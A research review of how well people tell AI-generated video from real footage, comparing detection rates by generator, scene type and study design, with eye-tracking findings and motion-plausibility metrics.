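The researchers' own collection, DF26, shows one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. It holds 271 real clips and 2,420 fakes from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Each viewer saw 30 clips, with five real and five fake from each of DF26, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2. CelebDF++ contains face swaps and animated faces, and DeepSpeak v2 contains face swaps, lip-synced clips and animated portraits. The instructions mentioned only short clips without sound and asked for an honest overall impression.

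Viewers completed 232 sessions. Shykula and colleagues did not record viewers' identities, but they estimate from the timing of the sessions that about 118 people took part, an average of roughly two sessions each.

| Collection | Fakes called fake | Real clips called real | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64.3% | 0.77 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 71.3% | 1.13 |
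| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 75.0% | 1.35 |

As the first section showed, viewers told real clips from fakes better than the near-chance hit rate of 52.6% suggests. Under the standard signal detection model, a viewer with a d′ of 0.77 who saw a real clip and a DF26 fake side by side would pick out the fake about 71% of the time, compared with 83% for CelebDF++. That fits the two-clip test by Klein and colleagues, in which observers reliably identified the synthetic clip.

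False alarm rates were similar for all three collections, and the clips came in random order, so viewers probably applied the same standard throughout. The DF26 fakes had fewer signs that viewers could use to identify them.

The DF26 answers listed by generator add up to 588 correct out of 1,151, which is 51.1% rather than the reported 52.6%. The discrepancy makes little difference, since d′ is 0.73 with the lower figure. The mixture of clips is a larger worry. Someone who has just watched a crudely animated portrait may judge the next generated speaker more leniently, and nobody in this experiment saw DF26 clips alone.

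Across all three collections, the median time from first pressing play to answering was 6.5 seconds for correct answers and 8.7 seconds for wrong ones. The clips lasted about five seconds, so a typical correct answer followed a single viewing. Taking longer seems to have been a sign of uncertainty more than of finding the fault.

CelebDF++ includes eight sets of face swaps, which keep the original movement, and viewers caught 59% of those (231 of 394). They caught 83% of the fakes from the other fourteen methods, which animate or lip-sync a face. Seven of those methods copy movement from another person's video and seven generate it from an audio track. Viewers caught 83% of both kinds, but the audio-based fakes should have been easier to catch if generated movement were the main clue. It is more likely that viewers noticed visual flaws, because older animation programs of both kinds often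 warp or blur the picture around the head.

By this measure, DF26's fully generated clips were slightly harder to detect than CelebDF++'s face swaps, which have a d′ of 0.91.

### Generator by generator

The average of 0.77 hides an enormous range. In the table, every d′ uses the same false alarm rate, 24.0%.

| Generator | Starts from | Answers | Fakes called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | text | 132 | 76.5% | 1.43 |
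| Wan 2.6 | text | 125 | 75.2% | 1.39 |
| Kling 3.0 | text | 118 | 58.5% | 0.92 |
| Wan 2.2 | text | 117 | 52.1% | 0.76 |
| Veo 3.1 | text | 118 | 47.5% | 0.64 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | picture | 113 | 46.0% | 0.61 |
| LTX 2.3 | text | 97 | 45.4% | 0.59 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | text | 96 | 42.7% | 0.52 |
| Wan 2.2 | picture | 128 | 33.6% | 0.28 |
| LTX 2.3 | picture | 107 | 25.2% | 0.04 |

Each hit rate is based on about a hundred answers, so it has a margin of error of seven to ten points. The middle rows are therefore too close to rank reliably, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be due to chance.

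Viewers were about as good at spotting Grok Imagine's clips as the older fakes in CelebDF++. They had essentially no ability to spot LTX 2.3's image-to-video clips. Sampling error alone could put the true d′ anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.28, so a slight ability remains possible. The comparison with the real clips is fair because each LTX clip starts from the first frame of one of them and so shows the same person, room and lighting.

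A generator's reputation poorly predicted how hard its clips were to detect. Grok Imagine had the highest public preference rating of the seven generators, but its clips were the easiest to detect. Viewers also caught Alibaba's Wan 2.6 more often than Wan 2.2, which came out five months earlier. They caught 65% of the clips from the four commercial generators and 47% of the text-to-video clips from the three open-source ones.

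That last result is surprising, and the way Shykula and colleagues put the collection together may account for some of it:

- The commercial generators made no podium clips, because the platform's terms restricted them. The open-source generators made all three kinds of scene.
- The files differ in quality. Real clips average 3.3 megabits per second and commercial ones between 2.6 and 4.9, but open-source clips have only 0.7 to 1.2. Compression smooths away fine detail, including faulty detail. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a clip with little movement and texture needs less data.
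- Veo 3.1's clips last four seconds, not five, which gives viewers slightly less to judge.

Wan 2.2 produces 16 frames per second, while most of the other generators produce 24, so its clips should look choppier. This could have helped alert viewers recognize them. Yet viewers identified only a third of its image-to-video clips as generated, so either they did not notice the choppiness or they took it for an ordinary fault of web video.

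All of these clips show someone talking, mostly with little movement beyond the face, head and hands. We can't tell from them whether viewers would notice that a walk was generated, or whether a generator that fools people with a mayor speaking at a podium could also fool them with her wading through a flood.

### Starting from words or from a picture

Shykula and colleagues tested all three open-source generators in both text-to-video and image-to-video modes. Viewers' detection rate was lower for image-to-video clips than for text-to-video clips, by 20 percentage points for LTX 2.3 and 19 points for Wan 2.2. Both gaps are about three times the standard error. For HunyuanVideo, the detection rate was 3 points higher for image-to-video clips, a difference well within the noise.

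Sarfraz and colleagues had found the opposite a year earlier. Their 87 viewers, who had no professional experience with AI, graphics or video production, watched 36 silent clips of 8 to 12 seconds and could replay them as often as they liked. Half the clips were real, and the themes were film, history and natural environments. The researchers made the fakes with text-to-video, image-to-video and outpainting. In outpainting, a model extends a real video beyond the edges of its frame, so the movement in the middle of the picture is real.

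| Technique | Generator | Fakes called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-video | LTX Video | 79% | 1.16 |
| Outpainting | Wan VACE | 49% | 0.33 |
| Text-to-video | Veo 3 | 43% | 0.18 |

Viewers in a study by Sarfraz and colleagues were poor at telling real clips from generated ones, with an overall accuracy of 60%. They answered "AI-generated" for 36% of the real clips and about 57% of the fakes, which is slightly less than half of all clips. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that people are biased toward assuming videos are synthetic.

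The results for image-to-video most likely disagree because each technique in the table came from a different generator (second column), so comparing techniques also meant comparing products. Veo 3 was one of the strongest commercial models of mid-2025. LTX Video was an open model designed for speed, and an ancestor of the LTX 2.3 that so thoroughly fooled Shykula and colleagues' viewers. Each technique was also represented by only six clips, each chosen by designers as the best of several attempts, so one or two bad choices could change a score substantially. Shykula and colleagues varied the technique but kept the generator the same, so their study is a much better test of this question.

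The starting picture may matter too. Every image-to-video clip in DF26 begins with a frame of real footage, which the model only has to continue. Sarfraz and colleagues' designers began from "a given image", which need not have been a photograph. Animating a picture that already looks artificial won't make it look real.

Clip length could also contribute. A generated clip drifts away from its first frame as it runs, and Shykula and colleagues note that the drift is greatest in the last frame. A clip of 8 to 12 seconds has about twice as long to drift as a five-second clip.

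### Real appearance, invented movement

Murphy and colleagues' dot films kept a real person's movement and removed the appearance. An image-to-video clip that begins with a real frame is almost the reverse, because the appearance starts out real and the model invents all the movement. Viewers who can spot false movement should therefore have an advantage with these clips, but viewers in DF26 had very little. Their d′ for the three image-to-video generators was 0.61, 0.28 and 0.04.

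In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, reviewers did much better on videos made the same way. Researchers gave nine generators the first frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and twenty students labelled the results "real", "generated" or "uncertain".

| Image-to-video from a real first frame | DF26, people speaking | Crisis scenes |
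|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2: fakes called fake | 33.6% | 67.5% |
| LTX: fakes called fake | 25.2% | 64.6% |
| Real clips called fake | 24.0% | 22.8% |

Since the false alarm rates are nearly equal, the difference can't come from viewers being more suspicious. d′ rises from 0.28 to 1.20 for Wan 2.2 and from 0.04 to 1.12 for LTX, though the LTX versions may differ. The obvious explanation is that the model has to generate far more movement for floods, fires and crowds than for a person in a chair, so there are more chances for visible mistakes.

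Differences between the reviewers are a serious rival explanation. The crisis reviewers received training on the interface and the labels, and each judged about 2,700 clips, nine out of ten of them fake. Even without being told the answers, they may have learned to recognise patterns in the nine generators' output. They could also open a sheet of 16 frames from each clip, where drifting objects and melting faces are visible without motion. To settle the matter, a single group of viewers would need to judge both seated speakers and crisis scenes from the same generators.

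The ranking of commercial and open-source generators also reversed. Crisis reviewers caught 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators and 52.9% of those from commercial ones, and all 20 reviewers caught a larger share of the open-source fakes. The hardest fakes to detect came from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, at 40.7% caught, and Kling, at 45.1%. This is probably the better estimate of how the two groups compare on demanding scenes, because every generator worked from the same frames and prompts. But the reversal shows again that detection rates depend on the combination of generator and kind of scene.

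### Runway tests its own product

The video-generation company Runway published the largest of these tests, *The Turing Reel*, in January 2026. According to the paper, 1,043 people each judged 20 five-second clips, half real and half from the company's Gen-4.5 model. The real clips came from a stock-footage library, and the model generated its clips from their first frames. Participants were right 57.1% of the time, with 58.0% on the real clips and 56.1% on the generated ones, which gives a d′ of 0.36.

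Runway had an interest in a low score, since it released Gen-4.5's image-to-video feature the same week. Drew's *AI Videos Nearly Indistinguishable From Real Videos, Runway Finds*, published on the day of the release, presented the test as a measure of the model's performance. Runway was stricter than most academic researchers in one respect, because it generated each clip once and did not edit or replace any. Sarfraz and colleagues, for example, kept the best of several attempts.

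The choice of real footage probably helped Runway more. Stock clips tend to be polished, well lit and slightly unreal, and participants mistook 42% of them for generated video, compared with 24% of the real clips in Shykula and colleagues' study. If Runway's participants had had the same hit rate but that lower false alarm rate, their d′ would have been 0.86 instead of 0.36. The low score therefore reflects the stock footage as much as Gen-4.5. The nine generators in the crisis-video study also included one from Runway, perhaps a different version. Reviewers correctly identified 59.7% of its clips as generated, for a d′ of 0.99.

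Runway's headline claim is that over 90% of people could not reliably distinguish its clips from real video. It counted people as successful only if they got at least 15 of the 20 clips right, and 99 of them (9.5%) did. The binomial distribution shows how little this rule can reveal:

- A person who guesses on every clip has a 2% chance of reaching 15.
- A person whose true accuracy is 57.1% has an 8% chance.
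- A person whose true accuracy is 70% has a 42% chance, so the test would usually fail them.

If every participant had the average ability, about 83 would have passed. The 90% figure is thus mostly a result of the 57.1% average and the shortness of the test. That average is reliable because it is based on more than 20,000 judgments, and it shows that participants did somewhat better than guessing.

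### The real clips matter as much as the fakes

*Sure Enough to Share?* used a broader sample of 973 US adults, recruited in November 2025 with quotas for age, gender and race. Each person judged 18 silent clips averaging seven seconds, from a pool of 21 generated videos and 21 real ones on the same topics. The generated videos came from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney and showed ordinary scenes, such as a hurricane seen through a windscreen or someone making avocado toast. The real ones came from social media, advertisements, documentaries and news.

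The researchers screened the generated clips roughly as a careful forger would. They rewrote prompts that repeatedly produced implausible motion and dropped videos with unnatural textures or persistent distortions, but deliberately kept some with small physical errors. Participants still identified 61.5% of the generated clips and 63.5% of the real ones. Individuals' average d′ was 0.66, and participants showed no bias towards either answer.

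| Test | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | d′ from pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis-video study | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 |
| Shykula and colleagues (DF26) | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
| *Sure Enough to Share?* | 61.5% | 36.5% | 0.64 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Runway | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.36 |

The hit rates all lie within nine points of one another, while the false alarm rates range from 22.8% to 42.0% and account for most of the differences in sensitivity (d′). Viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues, subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", had the lowest hit rate but the second-highest sensitivity. Ranking these tests by hit rate alone would put them largely in the wrong order.

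Some of the variation in false alarms probably reflects how suspicious the viewers were, and some reflects the footage. Stock footage and pristine landscapes increasingly look the way people expect generated video to look, while real news clips and interviews look filmed.

Maastricht University's *Seeing is no longer Believing* (2026), a poster on a survey of 109 people, reports a lower overall accuracy than any of these, 52.4%, and concludes that people are essentially guessing. It also reports that people assume by default that content is real. This bias can pull accuracy towards 50% even when viewers have some ability, so the score may understate that ability. Since all five tests in the table found some sensitivity, the poster is weak evidence that viewers have none.

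### People, animals and landscapes

In three of the tests, viewers did better on clips of people than on clips of scenery, as we would expect if their sensitivity to human movement helps them.

In Runway's test, participants were 58% to 65% accurate on clips of faces, hands and human actions, and 45% to 47% accurate on animals and architecture. A score below 50% means the generated clips looked more real to participants than the real ones did. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, accuracy was 65.9% on entertainment, which included sports and dancing, 63.8% on health topics such as exercise and cooking, and 57.8% on environmental topics such as wildfires and endangered animals. These scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.82 for entertainment and 0.39 for environmental topics.

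Sarfraz and colleagues' nature clips show how hit rates can mislead. Viewers caught 61% of the outpainted nature scenes, compared with 32% of the outpainted historical ones, and the researchers concluded that outpainting was easier to recognise in natural settings. But viewers also called 52% of the genuine nature footage fake. They were more suspicious of nature scenes without being much better at judging them, with a d′ of only about 0.23 for outpainted nature.

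These differences fit Kobayashi and Motoyoshi's finding that viewers tolerate a wrong playback speed more readily in water and trees than in people. A generated wave can break in many ways and still look realistic.

Movement isn't the only possible explanation, though. Clips of people also show faces, teeth and fingers, and viewers know exactly what those should look like even in a still picture. Runway included full-body movement as a category, but its published range of 58% to 65% covers faces, hands and actions together, so it doesn't show whether a moving body was easier to judge than a face. Both also differ in kind from what DF26 tested. A dancer has to keep her balance and move in time with the music, while a newsreader mostly has to move her lips.

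Feelings of unease don't seem to have helped either. In a pilot test for *Sure Enough to Share?*, 100 people rated how eerie clips of real and generated people seemed, on a seven-point scale between opposites such as "weird" and "normal". Generated clips averaged 3.26 and real ones 3.07, which was not a statistically significant difference. With only 21 clips of each kind, the pilot could have missed a small effect, but not a strong uncanny valley.

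### Longer clips, with sound

Viewers did far better in one test that departs from the usual short, silent clips. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used ASMR videos, in which someone taps, brushes, cuts or whispers close to a microphone to give viewers a pleasant tingling sensation. Nearly a third of the videos show cutting and crushing. The simplest clips last three to five seconds, and the more complex ones, with several steps and materials, can run to 20 seconds or more. Ten people judged real and generated clips, with sound when available.

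Their accuracy was 81% for clips from Google's Veo 3.1 Fast, 86% for Wan 2.2, and 91% for both HunyuanVideo and another open model, Open-Sora 2. Several factors may explain these high scores. The camera is close to the hands, and each time the knife touches the object, the contact must look right, change the object's shape and match a sound. A long clip also offers more chances to catch a mistake, as the earlier calculation about animation errors would predict.

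The group was tiny, however, and included researchers who work on video generation. The scores also move in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests about 80 judgments per generator. The published figures seem inconsistent, too. Wang and colleagues say they used equal numbers of real and generated clips, and they report an average accuracy of 87.5% and an average F1 score of 70. F1 combines the share of fakes that people catch with the share of their "fake" answers that are correct. In a balanced test with the reported accuracies, the average F1 would have to be at least 85. The mismatch would make sense if fewer than half of the clips were fake, but then a habit of answering "real" would raise accuracy. People probably did well on these videos, but the 87.5% is too uncertain to compare with results from the other tests.

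In the tests of silent clips, people did not consistently do better with longer clips. Runway's 5-second clips had the lowest d′ in the table and Shykula and colleagues' 5-second clips the second highest, with the 7-second and 8-to-12-second clips in between. *Sure Enough to Share?* cites a 2026 experiment by Davodi and colleagues in which detection varied with video length. This suggests that length matters when everything else stays the same, but differences in generator and footage between studies easily outweigh its effect.

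### Good judges and good fakes

Participants' accuracy in *Sure Enough to Share?* ranged from 22% to 100%. The best quarter averaged 82% and the worst quarter 45%, which looks like a large difference in skill.

Most of it is luck. Each person judged only 18 clips. If everybody had the same true accuracy of 62.5%, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 11.4 points, and the actual one was 13.7. Since variances add, this leaves a standard deviation of about 7.6 points for real differences between people:

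√(13.7² − 11.4²) ≈ 7.6

By that estimate, about two-thirds of participants have a true accuracy between 55% and 70%, and a natural expert who is right 85% of the time would be very rare. Younger people and those who used AI tools more often did somewhat better. On average, people predicted their scores well, expecting 61.9% and getting 62.5%, whereas the viewers in Köbis and colleagues' study were overconfident. But the weakest quarter overestimated their scores, expecting 59%.

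Reviewers in the crisis-video study each judged enough clips for luck to average out, but their results still differed greatly. One labelled only 18.8% of the fakes as generated and another labelled 87.5%, while accuracy on real clips ranged from 13.7% to 93.3%. Differences that large on both fake and real clips point mainly to different thresholds for calling a clip fake, with some people calling nearly everything real and others nearly everything fake.

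Accuracy varies at least as much between clips as between viewers. In the pilot test for *Sure Enough to Share?*, viewers classified the hardest clip correctly 25% of the time and the easiest 88% of the time, even after the researchers had removed unsuitable clips. The crisis-video researchers searched 16,038 generated clips for the most convincing fakes and found 1,080 that fooled all three of their first reviewers. Two new reviewers then watched those 1,080 clips, and both labelled 633 (58.6%) as real. If the two judged independently, each labelled such a clip real about 77% of the time. Reviewers labelled genuine crisis footage real only 71.9% of the time.

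## What viewers look at and what they say gave the video away

Detection rates measure how often viewers catch a fake but give only hints about how they do it. To find out more directly, researchers can record where people look while a clip plays and ask them what made them suspicious. Both kinds of evidence suggest that viewers attend to movement, but neither shows that they use it to spot fakes.

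### Where people look

Klein and colleagues tracked the eyes of 36 observers as they compared everyday clips, like those people post online, with generated ones. Inconsistencies in the way bodies moved stood out to the observers, who paid less attention to distorted textures.

The observers may not have based their answers on those faults. A person can take in waxy skin at a glance but has to follow a walk for a second or more, so viewers would look longer at movement even if both faults influenced their answers equally. Moving people may also attract the eye whether or not anything is wrong with them. According to the review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a fixation (a moment when the eye rests on one spot) shows where someone looked but not why. In one study it covers, viewers looked longer at subtitles written by GPT-4o than at professional translations, and understood less.

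Shi and colleagues used clips without identifiable people. Half of the scenes came from Physics-IQ, a set of filmed physical events such as a lit match going into a glass of water. The other half were stock footage of nature, wildlife, food and sport. The researchers used Google's Veo 3.1 to generate an imitation of each scene from one frame and a description, and no viewer saw both versions. The 40 viewers first watched 20 five-second clips and described each in a sentence. They then judged whether 20 other clips were real or AI-generated and, whenever they answered "AI-generated", said what made them think so.

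Viewers were right 66.4% of the time: 70.8% on the physics scenes and 62.0% on the stock footage. They correctly identified about 64% of the generated clips and mistook 31% of the real ones for generated, which gives a d′ of 0.85.

When viewers were looking for fakes, they made more and shorter fixations on generated clips than when they were only describing them, and their eyes jumped further between fixations. In one clip, a burning stick burst a balloon while a single stick on the apparatus turned into two. People describing the clip mostly watched the burst, while those looking for fakes paid more attention to the apparatus. Everyone did the two tasks in the same order, though, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the change.

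During the detection task, viewers' eyes moved in much the same way on real and generated clips. Their eye movements depended more on whether they believed a clip was real. Viewers who took a generated clip for real made significantly more fixations on it than viewers who recognized it as generated. Shi and colleagues conclude that expectations affect where people look, because people who suspect a fake look for faults that would confirm it. Another possible explanation is that viewers who find a fault keep looking at it, while the others keep searching.

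Movement can also draw attention away from a fault. In another generated clip, an orange ball rolled quickly across the scene while a tennis ball slowly turned from green to brown. The viewers who missed the fake had looked mostly at things other than the tennis ball. The colour change is a motion cue by the across-frames definition, but a viewer following the rolling ball could easily overlook it.

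### What a second viewing changed

In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 90 people watched each clip twice before judging it. The first 40 saw Physics-IQ scenes, half real and half copied by Veo 3.1. The other 50 saw the same scenes, mostly as copies from five other generators: Firefly, Sora 2, Pika 2.2, Runway Gen-4.5 and Kling 3.0.

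The first 40 viewers were right 78.4% of the time, 7.6 points more than the 70.8% scored by viewers who had seen physics scenes once in the earlier experiment. The second viewing may not explain the difference, because nobody gave an answer after the first viewing, and the two experiments used different people and a different selection of scenes. Scores in the earlier experiment also varied so much (a standard deviation of 24.3 points) that the 70.8% alone has a margin of error of about 7.5 points.

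The experiment does show that people changed where they looked. Shi and colleagues compared viewers' gaze with the output of SalFoM, a program that predicts from the picture alone where an average viewer will look. For generated clips, the correlation between the two fell from 0.600 on the first viewing to 0.547 on the second. People first look at whatever stands out and then look elsewhere. In a clip of a dispenser pouring juice, viewers watched the stream the first time, then paid more attention the second time to the level of the liquid, which wrongly stayed the same.

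For real clips, the correlation fell slightly further, from 0.591 to 0.525, so viewers seem to search for faults on the second viewing even when there are none. No group watched twice without looking for fakes, so some of the shift may also come from rewatching alone.

This time, viewers did watch real and generated clips differently. Their eyes travelled a 14% shorter path over generated clips on the first viewing and a 19% shorter path on the second, and returned to the same places more. *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the first experiment, cites a similar 2020 finding by Gupta and colleagues that people's eyes travelled further over real videos than over face swaps. Shi, Jiang and colleagues suggest that viewers' beliefs could have produced that difference too.

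The second experiment can't show whether gaze depends more on what viewers believe about a clip or on whether it is generated. Viewers were right nearly four times out of five, so most of the clips they believed to be generated really were generated. Sorting the clips by belief gave 18 significant differences in gaze, and 15 of them also appeared when the researchers sorted the clips by whether they were real or generated.

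Gaze carries some information about how real a clip looked. Shi and colleagues trained a program to predict, from eye movements alone, whether a generated clip would get a high or low average rating for realism. With the gaze of about eight viewers per clip, it was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 55% for always giving the more common answer. With one viewer, it was right only 56% of the time, barely better than that baseline.

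### The reasons viewers give

After the first experiment, Shi and colleagues asked viewers how they had told real clips from generated ones. They classed 25 of the 40 as using logic, meaning they checked the clip against their idea of how the physical world works. The other 15 used intuition and made comments such as "Everything looks too perfect". The logic group made more fixations, with shorter jumps between them. Shi and colleagues compared the groups' eye movements but not their accuracy, so their study gives no evidence that checking the physics works better.

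Brison, Daiboo and colleagues (2025), in *FakeParts*, asked viewers to explain each answer. Their fakes included fully generated clips and real videos that software had altered in part, for example by erasing an object or inventing the frames between two real ones. Viewers who answered "fake" tended to give four kinds of reason:

- unnatural transitions, jitter or overly smooth movement
- mismatched expressions, inconsistent eye or lip movement, or odd blending
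- blurry details, or lighting and shadows that did not match
- objects that behaved unrealistically or broke the laws of physics

Three of the four reasons involve movement, but Brison and colleagues do not report how often viewers gave each one. Some of the complaints about jitter may also have been caused by low frame rates. The real videos ran at about 28 frames per second, while most of the partly altered ones ran at 6 to 10, so a viewer could notice that a clip was choppy without noticing anything wrong with how the people in it moved.

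Experimenters can also suggest reasons to viewers. Sarfraz and colleagues told their viewers to rely on cues such as motion continuity, edge artifacts and consistent rendering. They then attributed the high detection rate for image-to-video clips to more recognisable motion cues. But they had asked viewers only whether each clip was real, so this explanation is a guess based on viewers' accuracy.

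### Marking every flaw

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs*, collected much more precise reasons. For their dataset, DeeptraceReward, trained annotators marked 4,334 flaws in 3,318 generated clips, partly so that developers could use the marks to improve generators. The annotators went through each clip frame by frame, drew a box around each flaw and recorded when it began and ended. They also explained 62.7% of the flaws in words, which GPT-4 then edited for consistency. One or two other people checked each clip, and a majority vote settled doubtful cases.

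Fu and colleagues sorted the flaws into nine categories, all of which they call movement-centric, but only some meet the across-frames definition. The last column of the table gives this report's classification.

| Category | Example | Share | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object distortion | a kettle seems to melt | 20.9% | often visible in one frame |
| Sudden blurring | a face loses definition mid-conversation | 18.8% | change between frames |
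| Object trajectory | a ball curves in mid-air without cause | 18.3% | wrong movement |
| Redundant object | a third arm appears during a gesture | 17.6% | often visible in one frame |
| Object merging | two otters blend into one shape | 11.2% | change between frames |
| Object splitting | a goalkeeper's body divides in two | 4.5% | change between frames |
| Background distortion | a parked car stretches as someone walks by | 4.1% | often visible in one frame |
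| Object disappearance | a football vanishes mid-kick | 2.5% | change between frames |
| Unexpected move | a beer glass slides by itself | 2.1% | wrong movement |

Only two categories, which together have 20.4% of the labels, are about something moving in the wrong way. Adding the four in which something changes between frames brings the share of motion cues to 57.4%. That overstates the share, because a single frame of two otters merging would look wrong. Without merging and splitting, the share is 41.7%. By either count, a large part of what the annotators marked as "movement-centric" would also be visible with the video paused.

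The percentages come from clips that Fu and colleagues chose for their movement, partly because people sometimes couldn't tell that nearly still clips were generated. This makes motion cues more common than they would be in a random sample. They also threw out clips with implausible physics or incoherent movement throughout, which makes motion cues less common. Two generators from 2024, Pika 1.5 and Kling 1.0, account for four-fifths of the marks, so the mix of flaws may be quite different in current video. The annotators labelled only 60.9% of the flaws by type, and about a tenth of those, including odd lighting and liquids, fell outside the nine categories.

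The average flaw lasted 4.0 seconds in clips that averaged 5.7 seconds, so most were on screen long enough for an ordinary viewer to see. If people miss them, it is more likely because they are looking at something else. But the annotators had advantages that ordinary viewers lack, and in 6.0% of cases even they could not tell whether the clip was generated.

### Reasons for wrong answers

Suppose a viewer says that the mayor's odd stride gave the flood clip away. This is useful evidence only if viewers complain about odd strides more often in synthetic clips than in real ones. The usual measure is a ratio:

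L = P(reason given | synthetic clip) / P(reason given | real clip)

If L is 1, the reason is worthless. If L is 2, it doubles the odds that the clip is synthetic.

None of the studies above reports L for a particular reason, such as odd movement. But viewers in Shi and colleagues' first experiment had to give a reason every time they answered "AI-generated", so dividing their hit rate (64%) by their false alarm rate (31%) gives L for all reasons combined, about 2.1. Brison and colleagues' viewers called 73.2% of the fakes and 24.2% of the real clips fake, which gives a ratio of about 3.0.

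Viewers often find reasons to doubt genuine footage. About a third of the "AI-generated" answers in Shi and colleagues' experiment, and a quarter of the "fake" answers in Brison and colleagues', were about real clips. The share would be higher outside the laboratory, where synthetic clips are presumably less common.

We would learn more if researchers published viewers' reasons separately for right and wrong answers. Jitter would be a good cue if viewers mentioned it for 30% of fakes and 5% of real clips, but useless if they mentioned it for 30% of both. Brison and colleagues already have much of the data for this, because they also asked for reasons on real clips. Their collection also records which parts of each partly altered video are fake, so they could check whether viewers pointed to the right place.

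Collections of marked flaws don't show how often people wrongly see flaws in real videos, which is the missing half of the ratio. Fu and colleagues' annotators marked flaws only in generated clips. *ExDDV* (2025), a similar collection of face deepfakes, contains two paid annotators' clicks on the flaws in the fakes but none on real videos. The newer *Verus-Insight* (2026) includes checks on real videos, but these record that things look normal, not how often people mistake them for flaws.

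A correct answer can also come with a wrong explanation. Fu and colleagues asked GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, to classify the clips and explain its answers. It classified 90.7% correctly but scored only 40.9 out of 100 when another model compared its explanations with the annotators'. Some of its explanations may have described real flaws that the annotators left out. People could likewise sense that something is off and then name the first oddity that comes to mind.

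### Whether viewers know when they are right

Viewers' explanations would be more useful if confident viewers were usually right. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, participants rated their certainty from 0% to 100% after every clip. Their average certainty was 63.7%, very close to their accuracy of 62.5%.

This match holds only for the group as a whole. The standard deviation was 17 points for people's average certainty, 13.7 for their accuracy and 20.5 for the difference between the two. Together, these figures imply the correlation between certainty and accuracy:

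r = (17² + 13.7² − 20.5²) / (2 × 17 × 13.7) ≈ 0.12

Allowing for luck in an 18-clip test raises the correlation to about 0.2, which is still low, so a person who confidently explains what gave a clip away is only slightly more likely to be right. Overconfident people were also more likely to call videos real, and people who rated themselves better at recognising AI-generated content tended to be more overconfident.

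## Whether generated movement is still physically wrong

When viewers find nothing wrong with a generated clip, either its movement is right or they have missed the errors. Detection tests can't separate the two, because they record only what people noticed. Software that measures the movement directly can show whether errors remain, but not whether anyone would see them. In the animation studies, people accepted quite large errors, especially away from the face.

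### Measuring a generated body

Fang, Xiang and colleagues built *HumanScore* (2026) to measure how plausibly generated people move. They prompted 13 generators for 51 kinds of movement, such as walking, ballet and badminton, each in a gentle and an intense version. Every prompt specified one person, visible from head to foot, in a plain studio with a fixed camera. Programs then estimated a 3D skeleton and body surface from each clip and checked for six kinds of fault. The table gives the scores out of 100 for real video and for the best and worst generator on each measure.

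| Measure | Example of a fault | Real video | Best generator | Worst generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra limbs | a third arm appears | 100 | 96.1 | 78.4 |
| Bone length | a forearm grows or shrinks | 92.0 | 94.9 | 59.1 |
| Joint range | an elbow bends backwards | 99.9 | 86.8 | 58.9 |
| Self-collision | an arm passes through the chest | 89.1 | 90.3 | 69.7 |
| Speed | a limb moves faster than a person's can | 97.7 | 97.1 | 73.9 |
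| Smoothness | the body jitters or jumps | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.1 |

Every measure except bone length uses the same formula:

Score = 100 × (1 − 0.5 × frequency − 0.3 × severity − 0.2 × persistence)

Frequency is the share of frames with the fault. Severity is the average size of the fault in those frames, from 0 to 1. Persistence is the longest unbroken run of faulty frames as a share of the clip. Suppose an elbow bends backwards with a severity of 0.5 for 12 consecutive frames in a 120-frame clip. The clip loses 5 points for frequency, 15 for severity and 2 for persistence, so it scores 78. If the elbow did this for just one frame, the clip would still lose 15.6 points. A viewer could easily miss a fault that lasts a twenty-fourth of a second, so a low score doesn't mean a clip looks wrong.

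Real internet videos scored 96.2 overall, higher than any generator. ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 Pro fast scored highest among the generators, at 92.6, and the open model CogVideoX-5B scored lowest, at 74.8. HunyuanVideo 1.5 scored 89.3, Google's Veo 3.1 fast 86.8 and OpenAI's Sora 2 81.7. These scores apply to the versions tested, and several of those companies have since released newer ones.

The gap between real video and the best generator, Seedance, may be no larger than the measurement error. Fang and colleagues set their tolerances so that movement captured directly in a laboratory scored almost 100 (99.8). Real internet videos scored 3.6 points lower, probably in large part because software has to estimate a 3D body from a single camera. Seedance scored another 3.6 points lower. The real clips showed the same kinds of action as the generated ones, but not necessarily at the same intensity,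 so part of either gap could come from what the people were doing.

The individual measures are more informative than the overall score. The best generators match real video, or come within a point of it, on bone length, speed and smoothness, which all depend on comparing frames. The largest remaining gap is in joint range, where even the best generator scored 13 points below real video. But software can check a joint angle in a single frame, and a viewer could see an elbow bent the wrong way with the video paused, so this is an appearance cue by the across-frames definition. The best generators in this test therefore seem to have more trouble with poses than with timing.

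Sora 2 had the lowest scores for both speed and smoothness, although it was among the better generators at avoiding extra limbs. Fang and colleagues report a trade-off between lively and stable movement, in which some generators produce smooth clips of people who move too little. Sora 2 may have scored lower because its clips contain more movement.

### What the score leaves out

Fang and colleagues call speed and smoothness "kinetic" measures, a word that usually implies forces, but they estimate no forces. They tried measuring ground contact and joint forces, then dropped both because depth is too uncertain in video from one camera. Their measures therefore wouldn't detect the mayor's boots sliding over the street in the flood clip, since her bones keep their length, her joints stay within their limits and her legs move smoothly.

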